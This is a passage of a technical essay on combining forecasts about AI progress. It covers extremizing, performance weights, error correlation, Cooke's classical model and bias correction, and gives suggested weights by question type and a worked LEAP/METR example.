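Bridgewater's AI forecasting system extremizes its forecasts by multiplying their log odds by 1.73, and any pool can do the same with some factor greater than 1. The argument for extremizing is that averaging can waste evidence. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) uses the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two people each see a different flip land heads, and both correctly raise their forecast of another head from 1/2 to 2/3. Averaging their forecasts gives 2/3, but the two heads they have seen between them justify 3/4. Multiplying the log odds of the average by about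 1.6 would give that forecast.

If both had watched the same flip, 2/3 would be the right forecast and extremizing would make it worse. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) concludes from such examples that, in general, averaging suits sources with overlapping evidence and extremizing suits sources with separate evidence. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that, under its model, extremizing slightly is more likely to help than to hurt, but isn't guaranteed to help.

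The Olympiad forecasts show the danger of extremizing. Extremizing the pooled 4.5% with a factor of 2 gives about 0.2%. Because AI won the gold medal, this would have lowered the log score from −3.1 to −6.1.

Part of the trouble is that, for an unusual event, moving a forecast away from 50% can move it back toward its starting point. This couldn't happen in the coin example because the starting point was 50%. But suppose everyone had started from a base rate of 1% for the Olympiad and raised it after looking at the evidence. Doubling the pooled forecast's distance from 1%, in log odds, raises it to 18%, whereas moving it away from 50% would lower it. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) makes the related point that an average of two experts counts their common starting point twice.

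Few AI questions have an agreed starting point, and most forecasters have seen much the same benchmark results and model releases. So the best default is an extremizing factor of 1, meaning no extremizing, until a panel's own resolved AI questions support a different one.

None of these rules can correct an error that every source shares. Any weighted average of the two Olympiad forecasts, 2.3% and 8.6%, lies between them, so choosing a different rule would not have fixed the combined forecast.

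### Weights from the log score

Performance weights can come straight from the log score. Treat each source as a hypothesis about how the world works. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses change with each outcome by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. After *n* outcomes,

odds = starting odds × (*p*₁ ÷ *q*₁) × … × (*p*ₙ ÷ *q*ₙ)

where *p* and *q* are the two sources' probabilities for what happened. The logarithm of each ratio is the difference between the two log scores, so with an even start each source's weight is proportional to e raised to its total log score.

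On the four AI questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the experts' total log score was −6.2 and the superforecasters' was −10.4. The difference of 4.2 gives the odds of about 65 to 1 from the earlier section, which turn an even start into a weight of 98% for the experts. If the four results count as one observation, the typical ratio of 2.8 gives them 74%. Other readings of the same tournament give lower figures:

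| Reading of the record | Experts' weight | Pooled Olympiad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent AI outcomes | 98% | 8.5% |
| One AI outcome | 74% | 7.0% |
| Inverse of average Brier score on the four | 58% | 6.0% |
| Equal accuracy on all 38 questions | 50% | 5.5% |

The third row weights each source by one divided by its average squared error, a common rule. With the same four outcomes as the first row, the weight drops from 98% to 58%. This is because the rule only compares average errors, while likelihood weighting multiplies small advantages together.

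To choose between the likelihood readings, one has to decide how independent the outcomes were. A standard approximation says that *n* results with an average correlation of *ρ* carry as much information as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the four AI results count as 1.6 observations and the experts' weight is 84%. With 0.8, they count as 1.2 and the weight is 77%. Since one wave of progress in language models raised all four, the lower end is much more believable.

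Whether to use the four AI questions or all 38 depends on which ones resemble the new question. Most of the 38 were about other subjects, including renewable energy and nuclear weapons, so they are weak evidence about benchmarks, but they do show that the experts were not better forecasters in general. For a new benchmark question, it makes sense to start near 74% and move part of the way back toward 50%, to around 60% or 65%. For a question about AI policy or economic effects, the record gives little reason to move away from 50%.

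The likelihood method also has a deeper flaw. It gives the probability that each source is right, assuming that one of them is. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes two experts who give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of landing heads. If the coin is fair, both are equally wrong, and weighting them equally gives the correct forecast of 50%. But under the likelihood method, each surplus head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% expert by four. A hundred tosses typically leave a surplus of about eight heads or tails, enough for odds of 65,000 to 1 in favour of one of the two experts, and more data makes the weights worse.

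Wang and colleagues also describe how this method, formally called Bayesian model averaging, ends up giving one source nearly all the weight. Another method chooses the weights that give the pooled forecast the best average log score. In the coin example, those weights are nearly equal. But this second method needs a lot of data. On the four AI questions, the experts gave the higher probability every time and every outcome happened, so the best-fitting weight for the experts is 100%.

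### When sources share their errors

A source's accuracy is only half of what determines its ideal weight. The other half is how far its errors resemble those of the other sources. For two unbiased forecasts of a quantity, with typical errors *s*₁ and *s*₂ and a correlation of *r* between the errors, the pooled error has variance

*w*₁²*s*₁² + (1 − *w*₁)²*s*₂² + 2*w*₁(1 − *w*₁)*r* *s*₁*s*₂

Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight that makes this smallest:

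*w*₁ = (*s*₂² − *r* *s*₁*s*₂) ÷ (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r* *s*₁*s*₂)

Two sources can be weighted by their typical errors and the correlation between those errors, using a formula that Wang and colleagues trace to Bates and Granger in 1969. Suppose source 1 has a typical error of 1 and source 2 has a typical error of 1.5. If the correlation is 0.3, source 1 should get a weight of 0.77 and source 2 a weight of 0.23. If the correlation is 0.8, source 1 should get 1.24 and source 2 should get −0.24.

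A negative weight can make sense when two sources make nearly the same errors and one exaggerates them, because the gap between their forecasts then indicates which way both are wrong. If source 1 forecasts a benchmark score of 40 and source 2 forecasts 60, the pooled forecast should be about 35. However, this works only if the correlation between their errors really is 0.8. The same weights would turn forecasts of 5 and 60 into a pooled forecast of −8.

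With more than two sources, correlation also determines how much weight a cluster of similar ones should share. Take three equally accurate sources, where A and B make correlated errors and C's errors are independent of theirs:

| Correlation between A and B | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
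| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the last row, B is a copy of A, so the two split the weight of a single source. The copying problem with AI forecasting systems is one case of this, and a superforecaster who has read the experts' forecasts is another.

The formula suits quantities such as benchmark scores better than yes-or-no events. When an event happens, every forecast below 100% was too low, so the errors are highly correlated even if the sources worked separately.

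### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Equal weights often do at least as well as weights that account for accuracy and correlation, although in theory they should do worse. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. In the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 time series, an equally weighted combination came third on the yearly series. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarises an influential 2004 study by Stock and Watson, which found that the best weighting schemes were often those that made little or no use of past data.

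The usual explanation is that people have to estimate the weights, and the estimates are poor. In the two-source example, suppose the true correlation is 0.3 but a short record suggests 0.8. These are the typical errors of the pooled forecast:

| Weights | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Best weights for a correlation of 0.3 (0.77 and 0.23) | 0.93 |
| Equal weights | 1.02 |
| Weights based on the wrong correlation (1.24 and −0.24) | 1.18 |

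Knowing the optimal weights would improve on equal weights by about 9%, while using the wrong estimate makes the forecast about 16% worse. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reports the same pattern in earlier theoretical work, where estimated weights could be further from the optimum than equal weights were.

The accuracy estimates are also unreliable. If two sources are equally good and their errors are independent, about a fifth of the time one will have errors at least 1.5 times as large as the other's over ten questions. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) reports that standard tests can't distinguish estimated weights from equal ones, because differences between weights are small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts.

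Weights fitted to one period can also fail in the next, and the sources' performance on AI shifted between 2022 and 2026. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) calls equal performance "arguably a plausible default" when there is no good way to distinguish between the sources.

The remedy is to shrink the estimated weights toward equal ones:

*w* = *λ* × estimated weight + (1 − *λ*) × equal weight, with *λ* = *m* ÷ (*m* + *k*)

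Here *m* is the number of independent resolved questions, and *k* is the number at which the record deserves as much trust as the default. No study has established a value of *k* for AI, but 20 is reasonable. In the two-source example, source 1 gets a weight of 0.69 if correlation is ignored. With *k* = 20, the shrunken weight is 0.56 after ten questions and 0.66 after a hundred. When the record is short, Wang and colleagues recommend equal weights or weights that ignore correlation, since earlier studies found that trying to account for correlation usually made forecasts worse. One can still use judgment to group obvious copies into a cluster.

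### Cooke's classical model

The best evidence that performance weights can work comes from the classical model, a method for combining expert judgments that Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed in 1988. Governments and researchers have used it for nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* describes it as the best-known method for weighting experts by performance, but a fairly demanding one.

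It works as follows:

1. Experts answer questions from their own field whose answers they don't know but the researchers know or will soon learn. They usually answer about ten, giving their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each.
2. Each expert gets a score for statistical accuracy, which is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated person would do this badly by chance.
3. Each also gets an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
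4. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts below a cutoff for accuracy get no weight. The method picks the cutoff that gives the pool the best score.

The accuracy score is extremely sensitive to missed answers. A well-calibrated expert who gives ten 90% ranges has about a 7% chance of missing three or more answers, 0.2% of missing five or more, and 0.001% of missing seven or more. In the 33 studies Colson and Cooke examined, the best expert's accuracy score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's.

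Performance weights were set using 80% of the questions in each study and tested on the rest. They did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42. The three researchers also shuffled the experts' answers at random within each panel. Experts' performance differed much more in the real panels than in the shuffled ones, so the differences in skill were not just luck.

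There are good reasons for caution. Cooke helped to write both papers, and the tests score forecasts by the method's own measure. On new questions, the performance-weighted pools were somewhat less statistically accurate than equally weighted ones, but scored better overall because their ranges were much narrower. Other researchers found a smaller advantage when they tested the method by leaving out one question at a time. Clemen found performance weights ahead in nine of 14 studies, which could be chance, and Lin and Cheng found no significant difference across 40 studies. Colson and Cooke reply that this test is biased, because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly gives that expert more weight when the pool is tested on that question. This objection is fair, but it doesn't establish how large the true advantage is.

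A comparison of point forecasts suggests that the gain from performance weighting is modest. According to Cooke and colleagues, averaging the experts' medians typically produced errors 1.65 times as large as those from the performance-weighted pool, and 1.46 times as large as those from an equally weighted pool of full probability curves. Dividing the first ratio by the second shows that equal weights made errors only about 13% larger than performance weights. Most of the improvement came from combining full curves rather than averaging medians.

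The method does best when one expert is outstanding, which helps to reconcile these results with the combination puzzle. Individuals in an expert panel can differ enormously in calibration, so identifying the well-calibrated ones can help a lot. The median superforecaster, the median expert and a sensible trend line already exclude most of the worst errors. Performance weights are therefore more promising within a group than between groups.

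A panel on AI could try this by asking each member for ranges on ten or more measurements due within a few months. The measurements should cover different subjects, because results on ten language benchmarks might all come in high or low together.

### What makes superforecasters better

Two sources can have the same score for different reasons, and the reason affects how much weight they should get in a pool. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that separates three components of accuracy. Bias is a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is how closely forecasts follow the things that determine the outcome. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome.

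Forecasting whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads shows how information, bias and noise differ. Without further knowledge, the right forecast is 25%. Someone who sees the first toss moves to 50% if it lands heads or 0% if it lands tails, and that variation is information. Someone who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, which is bias. Someone who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first also moves to 50% or 0%, but that variation is noise.

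In the model, an event happens if a hidden total of signals, *Z*\*, is above zero, and the forecaster responds to an imperfect version, *Z*. The three components are

bias = E(*Z*) − E(*Z*\*)

information = Cov(*Z*, *Z*\*)

noise = Var(*Z*) − Cov(*Z*, *Z*\*)

Satopää and colleagues applied this to 140 questions from the Good Judgment Project, using forecasts made 30 days before each question closed. The table shows how much each component contributed to the superforecasters' advantage, as a share of the other group's Brier score:

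| Superforecasters compared with | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 23.5% | 15.0% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |

In both comparisons, about half of the superforecasters' advantage came from less noise, meaning more consistent forecasts, and only about a fifth came from better information.

This matters for weights because averaging also removes noise. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) found that simple averaging improved forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise and did not remove bias. A single superforecaster therefore deserves considerably more weight than a single expert, but much of that advantage should disappear when we compare the medians of 50 superforecasters and 50 experts. That fits the near-equal accuracy of the groups in the 2022 tournament.

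The second paper also found that, except shortly before a question closed, plain averaging of superforecasters' forecasts did as well as methods that used their past records. At longer lead times, of up to 60 days, methods that adjusted the pooled forecast to fit past outcomes could add noise. Because these lead times were short and the questions were about geopolitics, the results are weak evidence about forecasts of AI in 2030. The model also needs far more data than AI forecasting has produced. The comparisons in the first paper used between 87 and 191 questions each.

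Untrained forecasters gave too much probability to changes from the status quo, which happened on only about a fifth of the questions. Superforecasters had almost no such bias. Their restraint about predicting change served them well in geopolitics, but it may help explain their errors on AI benchmarks, where rapid change was normal.

### Correcting a bias before pooling

If a source's forecasts are consistently too low, it is better to estimate the bias and remove it than to give the source less weight. For probabilities, this means adding a constant *b* to the source's log odds, and for dates, shifting them by a number of months or multiplying the predicted wait by a factor. When sources have different biases, their forecasts have to be corrected before they are pooled.

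Such a correction can be large. On the four AI questions, bringing the typical forecast up to 50%, as an accurate median requires, means adding 2.5 to the superforecasters' log odds and 1.3 to the experts'. In the running example, these corrections raise the superforecasters' forecast from 25% to 80%, the experts' from 5% to 16%, and the average of the two from 15% to 48%. Changing the weights alone could not raise the average above 25%.

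Four related outcomes are also weak evidence for changing a forecast that much. In the same tournament, both groups were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, so the bias doesn't apply to technology in general.

The bias may also have disappeared, since forecasters read about their mistakes and adjust. Superforecasters' earlier dates for software tasks in 2026 may be a sign of this, but experts' benchmark forecasts were still far too low in late 2025. The AI Digest survey's one-year forecasts were not consistently too high or too low on benchmarks, which suggests the bias is worse at longer lead times.

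Under the Brier score, correcting a bias that has gone costs as much as ignoring one that remains. In the example, either mistake adds 0.55², or 0.30, to the superforecasters' expected score. The best forecast is therefore a compromise:

forecast = *c* × corrected forecast + (1 − *c*) × original forecast

where *c* is the probability that the bias is still there. With a 30% chance that it remains, the superforecasters' 25% becomes about 42%. Recent results on similar questions are the best guide to *c*, and results from before the forecasters changed their approach should count for little.

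Corrections to dates can become outdated in the same way. Someone who still adjusts the AI 2027 scenario for progress at 65% of its predicted pace, after the pace has risen to 90%, would date an event that the scenario puts one year away about five months too late.

Correcting a source's forecasts also changes how much weight it should get. Shifting each group's four AI forecasts by the amounts above cuts the odds in favour of the experts from 65:1 to about 1.1:1. Fitting the correction to the same four outcomes exaggerates the effect, but the experts' advantage clearly came from being less pessimistic overall, not from knowing which results would be most surprising. Raising the superforecasters' forecasts and also reducing their weight because of their 2022 forecasts therefore penalises them twice for the same mistake.

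Weighting the experts more heavily without any correction can shift the forecast in the opposite direction to the one the 2022 results suggest. The experts did better in 2022 because they expected more progress, but in the running example they are the more pessimistic group, at 5% against 25%. Giving them a weight of 74% for their 2022 record therefore lowers the average of the two forecasts from 15% with equal weights to 10%.

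## Adjusting the weights to the kind of question and its date

In 2025 the superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected driverless cars to provide 8% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the panel's experts expected 20%. The two groups gave similar answers on the share of American work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030, with an expert median of 18%. The same people answered both questions, so the gap between the groups depends on the subject, and one fixed weight for each group can't suit both questions.

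AI questions fall roughly into five types: benchmark scores, research milestones, adoption and economic effects, decisions by governments and companies, and long-run outcomes without precedent. The types differ in how much past data exists and how soon forecasters find out they were wrong.

### Benchmark scores

Benchmark questions have the most data and the fastest feedback, so the trend line should get the largest weight for a score due within a year.

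One LEAP question shows how far people's long-range forecasts can depart from the data. In September 2025 the best proprietary models averaged 30% across four hard tests of mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected 70% by the end of 2030, and that superforecasters gave similar answers. One panellist cited work by Epoch AI implying that scores on mathematics and programming benchmarks take a little over two years to rise from about 10% to about 90%. On an S-curve that steep, going from 30% to 70% takes about ten months. The average of four tests may not follow a single curve, and the hardest test had further to go, but even if the rise took two or three years, the average would reach 70% well before the end of 2030.

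Among human forecasters, those who follow a benchmark closely deserve slightly more weight than superforecasters, because respondents to the AI Digest survey that Epoch AI reviewed forecast well a year ahead. The extra weight should be small because the Forecasting Research Institute found in spring 2026 that superforecasters no longer always expect slower progress than experts.

### Research milestones

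For one-time milestones, such as the proof of a famous conjecture, domain experts should get the largest weight, provided they work on the problem or on the AI systems attempting it. There is no series of earlier results to extend, and a trend line helps only if someone assumes which benchmark score would be enough. People close to the work may know more. Demis Hassabis's remark in January 2025 about a Millennium Prize problem, for example, turned out to be better evidence than most of the panel thought. A general survey of AI researchers isn't limited to people close to the work, and its median date for such a result was about 2054.

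AI forecasting systems have not corrected the human error here. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI published a proof of one in September. One 5% event occurring proves little, and Alexander notes that some experts deny that forecasting AI poses any special problem. But the human and AI forecasters erred in the same direction, so splitting the weight between them gives little protection against such errors.

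### Adoption and economic effects

Driverless taxis provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. These were the panel's median forecasts, with one panellist's own extrapolation for comparison:

| | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7% | 20% |
| Superforecasters | 2% | 8% |
| General public | 5% | 12% |
| One panellist's trend line | 1.4% | 18% |

The trend line assumes that the driverless taxi company Waymo keeps expanding its fleet 2.3-fold a year. It is closest to the superforecasters' forecast for 2027 and to the experts' for 2030. A share of 2% in 2027 would therefore count against the experts' 2027 forecast, but their 2030 forecast would still be in line with the trend. The groups also disagree less than their medians suggest, because the median superforecaster gave a 25% chance that the share would exceed 20% in 2030.

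Panellists with low forecasts pointed out that Waymo rides cost 30% to 40% more than Uber or Lyft, that the company had started in cities with little ice or snow, and that drivers' unions would resist. An AI researcher has no special knowledge of any of this. In the 2022 tournament, experts also overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture more than superforecasters did. Both are reasons to give superforecasters more weight when a forecast depends on building and operating physical things, though two questions about green technology justify only a modest shift.

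Changing the weights cannot fix the forecasts of work hours, because both groups saw a starting figure that has since been revised. LEAP told its panellists that generative AI assisted 2% of American work hours in September 2024. Revised estimates from the same source put the share in November 2024 at about 4.1%, with a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. The median expert forecast for 2025 was 4%, slightly below that revised estimate for 2024. If the experts were really predicting ninefold growth by 2030, the same growth from 4.1% gives 37% instead of 18%. Superforecasters also saw the 2% figure, so both groups should be shown the new one and asked again.

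Even with the right starting point, it would be somewhat unclear what the survey measures. One panellist asked whether a five-hour legal brief that AI helps to finish in 30 minutes counts as five assisted hours or half an hour. Economists who know how such surveys work deserve more weight on this question than people who know what the models can do.

Trend lines deserve about as much weight in forecasts of AI investment and revenue as they do in forecasts of benchmarks. Private investment in AI was about $130 billion in 2024. The median expert expected $260 billion in 2030, and superforecasters largely agreed, but one panellist calculated that linear growth would give $355 billion and exponential growth $997 billion. Forecasters in the AI Digest survey expected only about half the revenue that leading AI companies reached in 2025. A bubble could burst, which is a reason to keep the human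 forecasts in the pool.

Questions about jobs are different because many things besides AI affect employment. The median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, while the earlier trend implied 6.8%. If it does grow by 2%, economists will still argue about whether AI caused the slowdown. Because feedback on these forecasts is so slow and ambiguous, there is little reason to depart from equal weights.

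### Decisions by governments and companies

Superforecasters earned their title largely on questions about governments and their leaders, so their record is most relevant to those questions. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) gives another reason to put less weight on specialists in AI progress for such questions. Nardo argues that these specialists did well by taking trend lines seriously, and that this method is of little use for politics and culture, which will increasingly shape how AI develops.

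The main evidence is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. He correctly predicted that language models would become chatbots and then agents, and came close on the size of 2024's largest training run. He wrongly predicted that AI propaganda would surge greatly, the internet would divide into ideological blocs, personalised feeds would sort people into bubbles, and AI persuasion would change people's politics. Nardo adds that *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralise its AI labs by mid-2026, whereas DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

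These cases support a narrower conclusion than Nardo's. Kokotajlo was also right that AI revenue would cover training runs costing over $100 million by 2023, that 2026 would be the age of the AI assistant, and that companies would control how chatbots talk about their feelings. Those predictions concern business and adoption, while his mistakes were about how governments and the public would respond.

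The evidence is also thin. All four mistakes from 2021 concern AI's influence on what people read and believe, so they may amount to one error. The cases come from a single forecaster and his colleagues, and nobody asked superforecasters the same questions. Still, in all four, the change Kokotajlo expected was smaller than he feared or did not happen. Superforecasters' habit of expecting the status quo would have helped him, although it hurt them on benchmarks.

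Nardo also thinks AI forecasts are becoming less precise, because AI 2027 came with wide ranges of dates and the 2021 scenario did not. But a scenario with no stated uncertainty isn't usefully precise, and the wide ranges may be better calibrated.

A company's staff deserve more weight on questions about its next few decisions than on questions about Congress, because they may know about a product launch or a funding round months ahead. They may also have a reason to mislead, so what they predict is most useful when outsiders can compare it with their earlier forecasts.

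AI forecasting systems have done best on short-range questions about current events, where the Forecasting Research Institute found that the leading systems roughly match superforecasters. On a political question that will be resolved within months, a system that does its own research can reasonably get as much weight as policy researchers.

That record may not extend to conditional questions, such as whether AI companies would release fewer models if Congress passed a licensing law. Alexander reports that the systems the institute tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. Even an accurate answer might not show the law's effect, because Congress might pass it after a serious accident that would have slowed releases anyway. To study how well AI systems can tell causation from correlation, the institute's researchers are using *Freeciv*, a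 strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch the result.

### Forecasts ten years ahead or more

Most claims about long-range forecasting rely on a few famous successes or failures, according to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, and a proper experiment takes at least a decade to produce results. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored one of the few that exist. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. These are the average Brier scores over all three periods, on the 0-to-1 scale:

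| | Experts on the subject | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Knowledge of the field helped a great deal in forecasting questions about nuclear weapons but didn't help with questions about borders. When nuclear experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other forecasters, so they weren't just predicting proliferation more often.

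The experts' advantage did not fade with time either. At five years they scored 0.02 and the others 0.03. Given the overall averages, the gap at 10 and 25 years must have been about 0.03. On borders, experts had no advantage, and everyone's errors grew 2.5 times as fast.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. It included only four nuclear experts in 1988 and 11 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country, and a scale in steps of ten points led people to answer zero 65% of the time. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly, which AI does not. The results therefore don't justify giving AI researchers' forecasts about AGI a large weight, but they do suggest that a long lead time alone doesn't make expertise worthless. Chip factories and power stations, like weapons programmes, take years to build and are visible to specialists, so experts may keep an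 advantage in forecasting the physical inputs to AI even at long range.

Long-range forecasts of AI itself have a thinner record. Armstrong and Sotala reviewed past predictions in 2015, and Sarma and colleagues summarise the result as a "moving horizon", meaning that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the forecast. The dataset was limited, but if a group always gives the same interval, its dates contain no information about AI.

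Some current forecasts fit the pattern. LEAP's medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters were 24 and 21 years away when the panel gave them. Other forecasts clearly don't fit it. The researchers who gave 2047 for high-level machine intelligence in 2023 were also looking 24 years ahead, but respondents to a similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. Metaculus forecasters moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, so their date went from 50 years away to seven. A fixed horizon would have moved it to about 2076. The moving horizon therefore describes recent forecasts poorly, but it is a good reason to find out what date a source gave five years ago.

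### Adjusting for lead time

No study has measured how quickly one source's advantage on AI questions disappears, but the evidence suggests it happens over a period of years. The range around METR's trend widens quickly after the first year, and human benchmark forecasts have been much worse at two or three years than at one. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no link between short-run accuracy and long-run views. Prediction markets have two further weaknesses. Traders' money stays locked up until a question closes, and Sarma and colleagues warn that wealthy participants can manipulate thinly traded prices.

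A workable rule, though only a judgment, is to start with the weights for a question due in one year and halve their distance from equal weights for every two years beyond that. Equal weights are a third each for superforecasters, experts and a trend line or compute model, or half each for the two human groups if no model applies. A trend line that gets 40% at one year then gets about 37% at three years and 35% at five.

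It is also worth checking that a source's long-range and short-range forecasts are consistent. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance within 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most of Tetlock's forecasters who gave 10% or more for the first five years gave less for later dates than this formula implies. With AI, the chance may rise from one period to the next, in which case such forecasts would understate the long-range chance even more.

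### Whether to pool at all

Sarma and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that numerical weights are useful for AGI forecasts. Neither experts nor superforecasters have a track record on AGI, so any weight given to knowledge of the field relative to general forecasting skill is a guess, and the apparent precision of a pooled probability can obscure this. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance also still doesn't know whether a particular action would change that chance.

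They recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios instead. Defence planners don't wait to agree on the probability of a crisis over Taiwan before preparing for one. In the same way, governments could prepare for AI scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to handle, and decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. Suggested triggers for reconsidering include AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research.

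The lack of a track record on AGI is a strong reason to weight forecasts equally, but only a weak reason not to pool them. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, combining forecasts improved accuracy most for forecasts 25 years ahead, where a plain average did slightly better than a more sophisticated method. Planners also need rough probabilities to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to spend money on.

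Suppose a precaution costs $20 million and would prevent a $100 million loss if AI reaches some capability by 2030. It is worth buying if the probability is above 20%. In the running example, it is not worth buying at the experts' 5%, but it is at either of the other two forecasts or at the equally weighted average of 30%. If superforecasters and the trend line split the remaining weight evenly, experts would need more than 60% of the total to reverse the decision. Few people would defend a weight that high, so the decision is reasonably safe even though nobody knows the correct weights. A decision-maker who refuses to pool the forecasts cannot make this check and may follow whichever one is most familiar.

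When two camps have different models of the world, it is better to work through the consequences within each camp's view and pool only the final results, because averaging each question separately loses the links between events. Suppose one camp gives an 80% chance that AI automates AI research by 2029 and a 70% chance of mass job losses by 2031, while the other gives 10% and 5%. Both camps expect the job losses only if research is automated, so each camp's chance of both events equals its chance of job losses, and the average is 37.5%. A planner who averaged each question first would get 45% and 37.5%, and multiplying those would put the chance of both events at 17%.

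Forecasts should also stay separate, rather than be averaged, when a decision depends on a small chance of disaster. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk ended with medians of 0.12% and 20%. Averaging the probabilities gives 10%, while averaging the log odds gives 1.7%, a sixfold difference. Track records hardly help to show which forecast is right. If one source puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 5%, each year without a disaster multiplies the odds in favour of the first by only 0.99 ÷ 0.95, so they take about 17 years to double.

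Tetlock and colleagues found a similar problem with forecasts of nuclear war. In 1997 the proliferation experts gave an 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave 18%. No one did, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the experts would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 over the 10- and 25-year forecasts against 0.73 for the others. When deciding whether to take precautions against events like this, it is safer to show every source's probability and ask whether the precaution would be justified at the highest probability that has a serious argument behind it.

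### Suggested starting weights

The weights below are judgments based on the evidence so far. They apply to group medians, once the questions have been matched and any known bias corrected. All but the last row are for questions that resolve within about a year. An AI forecasting system gets its weight only if it has not seen the other forecasts. If a source is missing, dividing the remaining weights by their sum makes them add up to 100% again. Without an AI system, the running example comes to 36% with the benchmark weights and 26% with the physical-adoption weights.

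| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Trend line or compute model | AI forecasting system | Reason | Evidence that would change the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 20% | 25% (people who follow the benchmark) | 40% | 15% | Frequent scores; human forecasts often too low | Group medians beating a trend line fixed in advance |
| Research milestone | 30% | 40% (people close to the work) | 20% | 10% | Private knowledge matters; few earlier cases | Scores on many milestones, including ones AI failed to reach |
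| Physical adoption | 40% | 30% (industry specialists) | 20% | 10% | Experts overestimated other physical technologies | Driverless taxis' share of trips in 2027 and 2030 |
| Software use, investment and revenue | 25% | 25% (economists and industry staff) | 40% | 10% | Regular data; people underestimated revenue | A sharp fall in spending that people predicted and the trend missed |
| Jobs and economic output | 30% | 30% (economists) | 30% | 10% | Slow feedback and many other causes | Several years of scored forecasts from each source |
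| Government decisions | 50% | 25% (policy researchers) | 0% | 25% | Closest to superforecasters' proven skill | Policy researchers winning on the same questions |
| Company decisions | 40% | 35% (company staff) | 0% | 25% | Staff know the plans but have a stake | A scored record of staff forecasts |
| AGI and other long-run outcomes | One third | One third (several kinds) | One third | 0% | No source has a relevant record | Resolved AI forecasts made five or more years ahead |

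## A worked case with numbers

In spring 2026, LEAP asked its panel to forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that AI would reach by the end of the year. The question has a known starting value, forecasts from several groups and a lead time of under a year, so every step of the method applies to it. The calculation starts with what people knew on 20 April, when the survey opened, and then adds later news.

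### Matching the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute gave panellists a starting value of 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

All three are medians of the same quantity, but the event needs a more careful definition, because the best AI in existence may not be the best one METR has measured. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and names Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as models without a time horizon. A full evaluation takes about a thousand runs and usually at least one or two weeks, so a model released at Christmas would probably miss the deadline. The forecast below is for the highest 80% figure METR has published by 31 December.

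The forecast dates match less well, because some panellists may have answered after METR's much higher measurement of 8 May. But that measurement came near the end of a three-week survey, so the medians are still usable as April forecasts, though they may be slightly too high.

The question also has an unstated condition, that METR can still measure the best models in December. In a February progress report, METR (2026) had already called its enlarged set of tasks "nearly saturated", so anyone forecasting in April could have known that the question might not resolve cleanly.

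### Choosing a trend line

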